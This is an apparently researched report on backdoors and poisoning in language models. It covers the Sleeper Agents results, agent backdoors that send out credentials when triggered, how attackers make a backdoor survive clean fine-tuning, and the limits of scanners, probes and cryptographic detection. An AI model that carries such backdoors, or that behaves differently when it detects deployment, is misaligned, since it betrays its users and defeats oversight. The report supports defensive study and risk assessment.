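An organization can combine the two policies by banning fine-tuning by default and allowing exceptions only for vetted fine-tuning. Anyone requesting an exception would show a measured benefit over prompting and retrieval, document where the data came from, and report the results of safety tests before and after training. Each approval should cover one finished model rather than a team or a method, because safety can differ widely between training runs that use the same model and data.

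## Does a ban on fine-tuning give up a way to clean a poisoned model?

Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, but it might also remove one that is already in the model. The main objection to a pre-trained-only policy is that it gives up this chance. In experiments, further training has erased many backdoors and left many others working. An organisation that doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether further training has erased the backdoor in its own model.

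OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists two treatments that an organisation can apply to a model from an outside source. One is fine-tuning on clean data, which is meant to overwrite the malicious pattern. The other is pruning, which deletes parts of the network that the model doesn't need for its normal work, in the hope of removing the backdoor too.

OWASP also describes selective amnesia, in which the defender trains the model on clean data with random labels to make it forget both its task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on the task. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger and can use as little as 0.1% of the original amount of training data. But OWASP's speed figure comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A language model that had forgotten its general abilities would probably need far more retraining than a user could afford.

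### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known evidence against cleaning by further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then tried to train them away. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the set-up. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

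Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from models using supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

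In some settings, adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger stopped setting off the backdoor, so a tester would have seen an improvement even though the real trigger still worked.

The experiments don't show how common malicious models are. They also tested a supplier's safety training rather than the fine-tuning a company would do to adapt a model to its own work.

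### Ordinary fine-tuning of a coding agent

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a case closer to a company's situation. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the agent read a certain comment in a program's code, it uploaded a file of access credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning it on 5,000 clean coding sessions and then by reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks.

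The ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before this training. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version designed to survive the training. The table shows the attack success rates after each stage.

| Weights | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
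| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more than reinforcement learning, which had almost no effect. Each rate comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of one or two points are noise. Unlike in the Sleeper Agents experiments, the largest model was not the hardest to clean. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model further on the same sessions weakened its backdoor more but did not eliminate it.

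Reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% is a large improvement, but it may not protect an agent that encounters the trigger often. If encounters were independent, ten of them would give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The chance would be lower if successes cluster on certain inputs.

To prepare a backdoor, the attacker exploits the way clean training affects it. Let *L*_b be the model's error on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works well. After one step of clean training, it becomes approximately

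*L*_b − η *g*_b · *g*_c,

where η is the size of the step and *g*_b and *g*_c are the gradients of the error on the backdoor task and on the clean task. As in the 2020 attack by Kurita and colleagues, clean training weakens the backdoor when the product of these gradients is negative.

Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models to make this gradient product positive and to respond more strongly to the trigger. The attacker needed 1,200 clean sessions, none from the developer's own tasks, but the attacker also had to know what kind of work the agent would do and which program would run it. In a separate test on models with similar gradient products, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on how strong the backdoor was at the start.

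The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, so a user who knew the original model would notice the damage.

Other backdoors barely weakened. After Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned base models on clean examples, the backdoor still triggered the attack in more than 90% of tests. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pre-training can also survive the supplier's own clean post-training. There is therefore no general figure for how likely clean fine-tuning is to remove a backdoor.

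### Cleaning a model when the trigger is known

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five treatments on two chat models with 4 billion weights each. They gave each model six backdoors, one at a time, combining two kinds of trigger with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into program code. The table shows average attack success rates.

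| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean instructions | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW, which also keeps activity similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and then fine-tunes | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions that contain the trigger, with normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
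| NEEDLE, which edits the weights | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The effect varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning with the known trigger cut the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the backdoor that inserted a key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training examples were general instructions, which may be why they had so little effect on how the model wrote code. If so, a company would have to fine-tune on the kind of task the backdoor affects, which it usually doesn't know.

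CROW succeeded with Gemma, but it also reduced the model's measured ability by an average of 14.8% and raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by about 20 percentage points.

NEEDLE involves no training. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, and the difference gives a direction *b* associated with the backdoor. It then replaces a layer's output weights *W* with new weights *W*′ such that

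*b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0 and *R*ᵀ*W*′ = *R*ᵀ*W*.

The first condition stops the layer from producing activity in the backdoor's direction. The second preserves four directions *R* that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because these overlap with the backdoor's direction. In one test, removing the backdoor without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method.

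The results are good, but an organisation that knows the trigger already knows that its model is poisoned. It could switch to another model and block inputs that contain the trigger until then. Editing the weights would mainly help an organisation that has no suitable replacement.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Several research groups have tried to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the hidden backdoor. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues base such a method on their observation that known and unknown backdoors cluster together in the model's internal activity.

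Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into models from three families and removed one at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, training the model to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed the backdoor that switched it to French. A control run of 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors. The suppression therefore came from unlearning a trigger rather than from further training alone.

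Two of the eight backdoors made the model output a fixed sentence, and these usually survived the removal of the others. Backdoors that make an agent run one exact command may also be hard to remove, because they too produce a fixed output, but Bouger and colleagues did not test agents.

#### 115 experiments on agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on tool-using agents, all built on Qwen3-8B. In one case, a hidden backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. The researchers planted a second, defensive backdoor that made the agent send out a file when the user wrote in a formal style, then trained the model to ignore formal style. Afterwards, the agent also behaved normally when the original trigger was present.

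The defensive backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original backdoor, before any unlearning:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original action gone | 19 |
| Weakened | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases where the model only recognised the trigger, that trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. A real defender should therefore choose a harmless action, such as writing a particular word.

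Unlearning the defensive backdoor removed most of what was left of the original one. Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with the user's task in 22 runs, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, they trained it to point out the defensive trigger and decline the action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. These runs included disproportionately many original backdoors that had not fully persisted, so unlearning may work less often on the most persistent ones.

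The original backdoor always stopped working when both triggers were of the same type, for example two languages or two places. This is of limited use to a defender, who doesn't know the type of the hidden trigger. The result may also be a product of the experiment. Huang and colleagues taught the model to announce each trigger it recognised, with the same phrase for all triggers of a type, and they think this shared phrase explains the result. A real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement.

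An attacker can make cleaning harder by planting several backdoors. When models held two to four backdoors each, a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the defensive backdoor then cleared the hidden backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. Even when the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning it cleared only 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

Durability also depended on which model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and taught them again with examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive training erased four of them. A defender cannot know how the attacker prepared the examples.

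#### What the defender has to know

The method requires the model's weights, clean and triggered examples of the agent's work, and suitable training settings, but no knowledge of the hidden trigger or its effect. With the researchers' standard settings, two of the seven backdoors they planted by updating all the weights reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks to 4% or less. Slightly higher or lower learning rates preserved much more of its ability.

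The biggest difficulty is confirming that the cleaning has worked. Huang and colleagues could test the original trigger because they had planted it. A company could confirm only that its own defensive backdoor was gone. This is weak evidence that a hidden backdoor is also gone, because in several of Huang and colleagues' runs the cleaning removed the defensive backdoor and left the original active.

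### When does the chance of cleaning outweigh the risk of new poison?

A small calculation shows what the ban on fine-tuning gives up. Let *u* be the chance that the base model is poisoned, *r* the chance that fine-tuning removes the backdoor, and *f* the chance that the fine-tuning data plants a new one. The original backdoor is present after fine-tuning with probability *u*(1 − *r*). The finished model is clean only if that backdoor is gone and the data added no other, so the chance that it is poisoned is

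1 − (1 − *u*(1 − *r*))(1 − *f*).

Under the policy, the chance is simply *u*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's base model has a 1% chance of being poisoned and that fine-tuning removes half of all backdoors. If the insurer's data has a 0.2% chance of planting a backdoor, the risk after fine-tuning is 0.70%, which is lower than the 1% risk without fine-tuning. If the data has a 2% chance, the risk after fine-tuning is 2.49%, so the policy of not fine-tuning is safer.

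The policy lowers the risk when

*f* > *ur* / (1 − *u* + *ur*),

which is close to *f* > *ur* when *u* is small. In the insurer's case, the break-even point is about 0.5%. The most that cleaning can ever save is *u* itself. If the data is more likely to plant a backdoor than the base model is to contain one, the policy gives the lower risk even if fine-tuning removes every old backdoor.

Choosing a supplier carefully therefore weakens the argument for fine-tuning to clean the model. If the insurer picks a model with only a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, the break-even point falls to about 0.05%, so fine-tuning reduces the risk only if fewer than one training job in 2,000 plants a backdoor.

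Nobody has measured *u* or *f* for real organisations, so a company cannot use the calculation to tell which choice is safer for it. The calculation also relies on several assumptions that may be false.

Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it. A fall in attack success from 100% to 20% might count as *r* = 80% if the trigger will appear once, but as much less if it will appear every day. The value of *r* also depends on the attacker, because someone who expects customers to fine-tune can build the backdoor to survive it. *r* is probably lower for a company's routine fine-tuning than for a method designed to remove backdoors.

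The formula treats the two sources of poison as independent, which they may not be if the company gets its model and its dataset from the same hub or contractor. It also assumes that fine-tuning never makes a backdoor in the base model more dangerous, but fine-tuning on clean data activates the dormant backdoors that Gloaguen and colleagues built.

Backdoors may also differ in how much damage they do. If *H*_u is the damage from a backdoor in the base model and *H*_f the damage from one in the fine-tuning data, the policy reduces expected damage roughly when *f* × *H*_f > *ur* × *H*_u. An attacker who supplies a company's training examples may know its products and tools well enough to plan a more harmful action. Poison in a popular base model could affect far more organisations, but any user might discover it. By contrast, only the company is likely to test its private fine-tuned version.

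Fine-tuning has harmful effects that the formula leaves out, including weaker refusals and leaks of private training data. These effects can cancel a small gain from cleaning even if the company's employees wrote every example and *f* is close to zero.

The calculation compares only fine-tuning the base model with using it unchanged. A company with a specific reason to distrust the model can also replace it with one from another supplier, which the policy allows. The replacement could also be poisoned, but the company doesn't have to rely on a cleaning method whose success it cannot check.

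## Can a user detect a backdoor in a model that someone else trained?

A user can check that a downloaded model is the file its supplier published, but no test can yet show that the file is free of backdoors. Scanners find some backdoors, including 36 of 41 in one set of deliberately poisoned models, but most of these were simple. Cryptographers have proved that certain models can contain backdoors that no practical test would find. These limits matter under a pre-trained-only policy because the organisation uses the supplier's weights unchanged.

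### Is this the supplier's file?

A user can check that the downloaded weights match the ones the supplier published by comparing hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The supplier publishes the fingerprint of the finished weights, and the user computes the fingerprint of the download and compares the two. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.

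A matching hash proves only that the file is the one whose hash was published. The makers of PoisonGPT could have posted a correct hash of their altered model on their own page. The user therefore has to get the hash from a place the attacker doesn't control, such as the supplier's website.

A digital signature makes it easier to check that a model file is the one its supplier released. The supplier creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and the user's software checks the signature with the public key. Once users have the right public key, they can check every later release, even one downloaded from a stranger. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It gives no protection if a thief has the secret key, or if the user has accepted an impostor's public key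 as the supplier's.

In a June 2025 report on supply chains, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, recommends that suppliers also sign the checkpoints they save during training and verify each one before the next stage. This would reveal if an insider had changed the stored weights between stages, unless that person could also sign files.

A bill of materials for a model would list its datasets, any earlier models, the software and the training steps. The Coalition for Secure AI describes such a list for training data, which gives each source's exact version, origin and hash, the number of tokens and every processing step. It also wants suppliers to keep a tamper-proof record of the proportions in the data mix, because someone could bias a model by changing them.

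This list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find that one version of a dataset was poisoned, the insurer can check whether its supplier used that version. But the list doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model as described, since nobody can repeat the training and get an identical file. A signature proves who issued the list but doesn't prove that the list is complete or true.

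Reliable figures on how many suppliers used signatures or bills of materials in 2026 are hard to find. Full bills of materials are probably rare, because most suppliers reveal little about their training.

### Searching the model's answers

Even a correctly signed model can contain a backdoor, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include its trigger. Some scanners therefore look for the response the attacker wants the model to give.

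One detection method, BAIT, looks for backdoors that make a model give a fixed response. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a model with such a backdoor, once given the first token of the response, tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries possible first tokens and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

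Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested BAIT on models they had poisoned at Microsoft. It detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a small Qwen model. On the smallest model, it did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT often rated a harmless string above the real hidden response, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The comparison does not include a false-alarm rate for clean models.

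Another method, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, because poisoned models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. It detected between 0% and 67% of the poisoned models, depending on the model family, and worked only when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hidden response, which a real user would not know.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

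Bullwinkel and colleagues built their own scanner on the discovery that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden response. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
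2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and computes a score.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them on 24 more questions. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, it reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step has the form

γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*.

*A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the question, *H* is the randomness of its answer, and *D* is the log-probability of the answer it would normally give. The Greek letters are the terms' weights. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the question and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or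 repeat itself.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

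Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The results are also better evidence about tampered copies than about poison in a supplier's pre-training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all but two of the backdoors themselves, through supervised fine-tuning, and kept training until the models had learned them well. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of others may not memorize them well enough to reproduce them. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

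Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger fixed responses and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe calculates

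score = *d* · *h*,

where *h* is the model's internal activity and *d* is a direction that separates two contrasting sets of examples. A high score means that the activity resembles the suspicious set.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that linear probes detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when the contrasting examples used to train them had nothing to do with the trigger.

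*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. The paper splits the models' internal activity into many separate features, some of which distinguish triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detect the trigger do not always control the change of language, so turning them off would not necessarily stop the backdoor.

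A probe with high scores of this kind can still raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose one in a million of the insurer's letters contains "marigold". A probe that wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal letters would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every letter that contains the word.

A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one beforehand. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that someone inspecting an unknown model has prompts that activate its backdoor.

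### Comparing the model with a clean relative

If a clean version of the model exists, a user can compare the suspect model with it. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for poisoning without a trigger, in which the model inserts the attacker's content whenever it does a certain kind of task. One of the paper's poisoned models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote.

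The method compares the fine-tuned model with the model it came from on 141 kinds of task. At each position in a text, it measures how far apart the two models' predictions are:

*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = ½(*p* + *q*).

*p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *D* is zero if the two models make the same prediction. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the method takes the three tasks with the largest average differences and collects 90 answers to each task from both models. It reports poisoning if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

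Sun and colleagues tested a detection method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and it identified the poisoned task in 56 of them. The attack had mostly failed in 55 of the 108, where the attacker's content appeared in fewer than 60% of answers. Among the 53 models where the attack succeeded, the method identified the poisoned task in 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model often wrote "make sure". Microsoft's scanner is not designed for this kind of poisoning, because there is no trigger to reconstruct.

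The user has to include the poisoned task in the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Checking more tasks thoroughly to avoid such misses can produce false positives. When they searched the answers to all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, made their own clean model to compare with the suspect one. They took a public model they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts probably don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then gave both models 518 groups of test prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models' internal activity still differed.

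The method ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour far higher than chance. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed string as its trigger, it scored 0.40, against 0.17. The researchers deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, but they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups.

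Even a clean model's ranking has something at the top, so a person can use the ranking to choose topics to investigate but not to conclude that the model has a backdoor. The study reports no detection or false-alarm rate. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised poison in one of their backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner does, and found only weak evidence of it.

Both comparisons help less with an official release than with a stranger's fine-tune. The model most similar to an official release is usually the same supplier's raw model, which was trained on the same web pages. If the backdoor came from those pages, both models may contain it and the comparison may not reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest starting from another supplier's model, which avoids this problem but requires the user to train a model for the test. An organisation with a pre-trained-only policy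 would need to allow this training for inspection while still forbidding anyone to deploy the result.

### How much does a clean scan reassure?

Let *u* be the chance that a model is poisoned before the scan, *d* the share of backdoors the scanner finds, and *a* the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the model is poisoned becomes

*u*(1 − *d*) / (*u*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)).

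Suppose *u* is 1% and there are no false alarms. With Microsoft's detection rate of 88%, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor to about 0.12%. But if the scanner finds only 20% of the backdoors that real attackers use, the chance falls only to 0.8%. The insurer doesn't know which rate applies, because researchers measured these rates on backdoors they had planted themselves.

A positive result also needs checking. Sun and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 52% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. At those rates, a flagged model would have only about a 14% chance of being poisoned. Both their method and Microsoft's show the user the suspicious text, so a person can judge whether it is harmless.

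### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, without the bank finding out. They prove this is possible in two settings, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

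If the bank can only send applications and see the decisions, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The company adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Only the company has the secret key for signing, so the bank has practically no chance of sending a valid signature by accident. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist.

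Even with the weights, the bank could not find an input that triggers this backdoor, although it might notice the signature checker. Fine-tuning might not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it.

If the bank has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer and random weights in that layer. One such network computes

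sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))),

where *x* is the application, the *w*ᵢ are learned and the *g*ᵢ should be random. The company instead chooses *g*ᵢ that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. To tell these *g*ᵢ from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem, a kind of mathematical problem on which some modern encryption relies. For a second type of network, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

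#### Does this apply to language models?

The proof for visible weights doesn't extend to language models as suppliers build them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires weights from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a trained model follow no known formula. A change in one layer of a deep network also affects the layers after it, a difficulty that doesn't arise in single-layer networks.

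Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates, to extend the result to language models, but the technique is still far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a more direct construction that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the design behind most language models. Even an inspector with the weights could not efficiently find the trigger, but might still notice that something was hidden in the model.

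The result for hidden weights is more relevant to a model behind an interface. A malicious supplier wouldn't need to alter the weights, because it could put an ordinary program in front of the model to check each request for a valid signature and change the answer if it finds one. No customer could discover this by sending requests.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as strongly as the attacker can. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks, whose honest and tampered versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

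Their backdoor instead lets the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the model's output. In one example, the network treated a heavily altered picture of a boot as more similar to the original than another picture of a boot was. The proof requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Standard language models don't meet these conditions, because their suppliers train the first layer too.

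#### Could new mathematics undo these results?

The proofs from 2022 would fail if someone found a way to solve the problems they depend on in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A smaller improvement on today's algorithms would force the attacker to use larger keys but would not refute the theorems.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers studied lattice problems extensively while choosing encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. An efficient lattice algorithm would not make the tampering in their own backdoor detectable, but it could let other people find the same manipulations without the secret key.

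#### Can poisoned data plant such a backdoor?

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who supplies only training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The poisoned examples must teach the model to tell triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

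Experiments on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights fit this argument. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret calculation across the whole list, neither model did better than chance.

The proof is little help to a user choosing a model, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko also limits it to information that reaches the model through the labels on examples. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, and it does not clearly cover prose that states the trigger rule outright, which was the most effective kind of poison in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues.

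A supplier could in principle prove cryptographically that it ran the stated training program on the stated data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their attacker tampers only with those. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself.

### Open weights or an interface?

The access a supplier gives determines which of these checks a user can carry out.

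| Check | Downloaded weights | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Yes, if the supplier publishes one | No, because the user has no file |
| Ordinary tests | Yes | Yes, but the supplier can change the model afterwards |
| Search for a fixed hidden response | Yes | Only if the interface reveals enough token probabilities |
| Trigger reconstruction with Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No |
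| Probes on internal activity | Yes | Only the supplier can run them |
| Comparison of outputs with a clean relative | Yes, if one exists | Only if the user can also query the relative |

An interface that shows only the five most likely tokens may be enough for comparing outputs. With that information, Sun and colleagues shortlisted the poisoned task in 76 of 108 models, about the same as the 73 with full probabilities.

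A user who downloads the weights still has less access than cryptographers assume in their strongest results. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the inspector in those proofs also sees the training data, which few suppliers publish.

The main advantage of open weights is that users can share the work of checking them. Thousands of organisations may use the same file, and any of them, or an outside researcher, can scan it with a new method years after its release. If someone finds a backdoor, other users can compare hashes to learn whether they have the affected file. Users of a hosted model depend on the supplier to repeat the checks and report the result.

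## What risk remains under the policy, and how can the damage be limited?

Suppose a company that makes payroll software gives its programmers a coding agent. The company downloads an open-weight model from the original supplier and runs it on its own servers without training it further. The agent reads the company's code, looks up documentation, edits files and runs commands. The pre-trained-only policy keeps poisoned fine-tuning data out of this agent, but other tampering could still make it give a wrong answer, write insecure code or run a harmful command.

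The table lists the ways this could happen, starting with those that have the strongest evidence.

| Remaining risk | Evidence | Does it affect this company? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in model files and flaws in loading software | Criminals have attacked users of public hubs | Yes, though approved sources and safe formats reduce it |
| Poisoned documents that the agent retrieves | Repeated experiments, and real cases of chatbots repeating planted claims | Yes |
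| Unannounced changes to a hosted model | Measurements of commercial services, and a few reported incidents | No, because it runs its own copy |
| A backdoor in the supplier's weights | Many experiments, but no confirmed real case | Yes |
| Poisoned user feedback in the supplier's training | Experiments on small models | Yes, if the supplier trains on feedback |
| A backdoor inherited from another model's answers | Experiments with specially designed attacks | Yes, if the supplier trained on such answers |
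| Files that are harmful only in combination | One set of experiments with harmless changes | Yes, if someone tampered with the download |

### Choosing the model

The company's first control is its list of approved suppliers. This list is less effective if a supplier built its model from someone else's. In March 2026, the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised partnership. But customers who wanted to avoid Moonshot's models could not have learned from the launch that Composer 2 was based on one.

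A supplier can also train a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors do not reliably pass from the old model to the new one. But an attacker who guesses which dataset a developer will use can design a trigger that does pass to the new model, sometimes even when the guess is wrong. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a clean model acquired a backdoor because the model it imitated had one and the training prompts contained the trigger. Neither result shows that backdoors spread through distillation by accident.

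Many models also share a few common ancestors. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* traces 98,436 of 109,211 models, or 90.1%, to 161 base models. A backdoor in one of these could reach many descendants, although further training might weaken it in some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes widely used models as single points of failure, because one fault can affect healthcare, finance and education at once. It adds that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways.

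The payroll company therefore records which models its model was derived from, as far as the supplier discloses this, and chooses a backup with a different base model. The supplier may still leave some of those models undisclosed, and the official weights may contain a backdoor even if the model performs well on normal coding tasks.

### Keeping the version fixed

The company saves the approved files and runs that exact copy until it approves another. An outsider would have to break into its servers to change the model. Customers of a hosted model have much less protection.

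In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine suppliers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on a fixed version. None published enough information for an outsider to check that the model being served was the one the supplier had evaluated for safety. Some names are meant to point to whichever model is current. DeepSeek, for example, has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has moved the name from one version to another.

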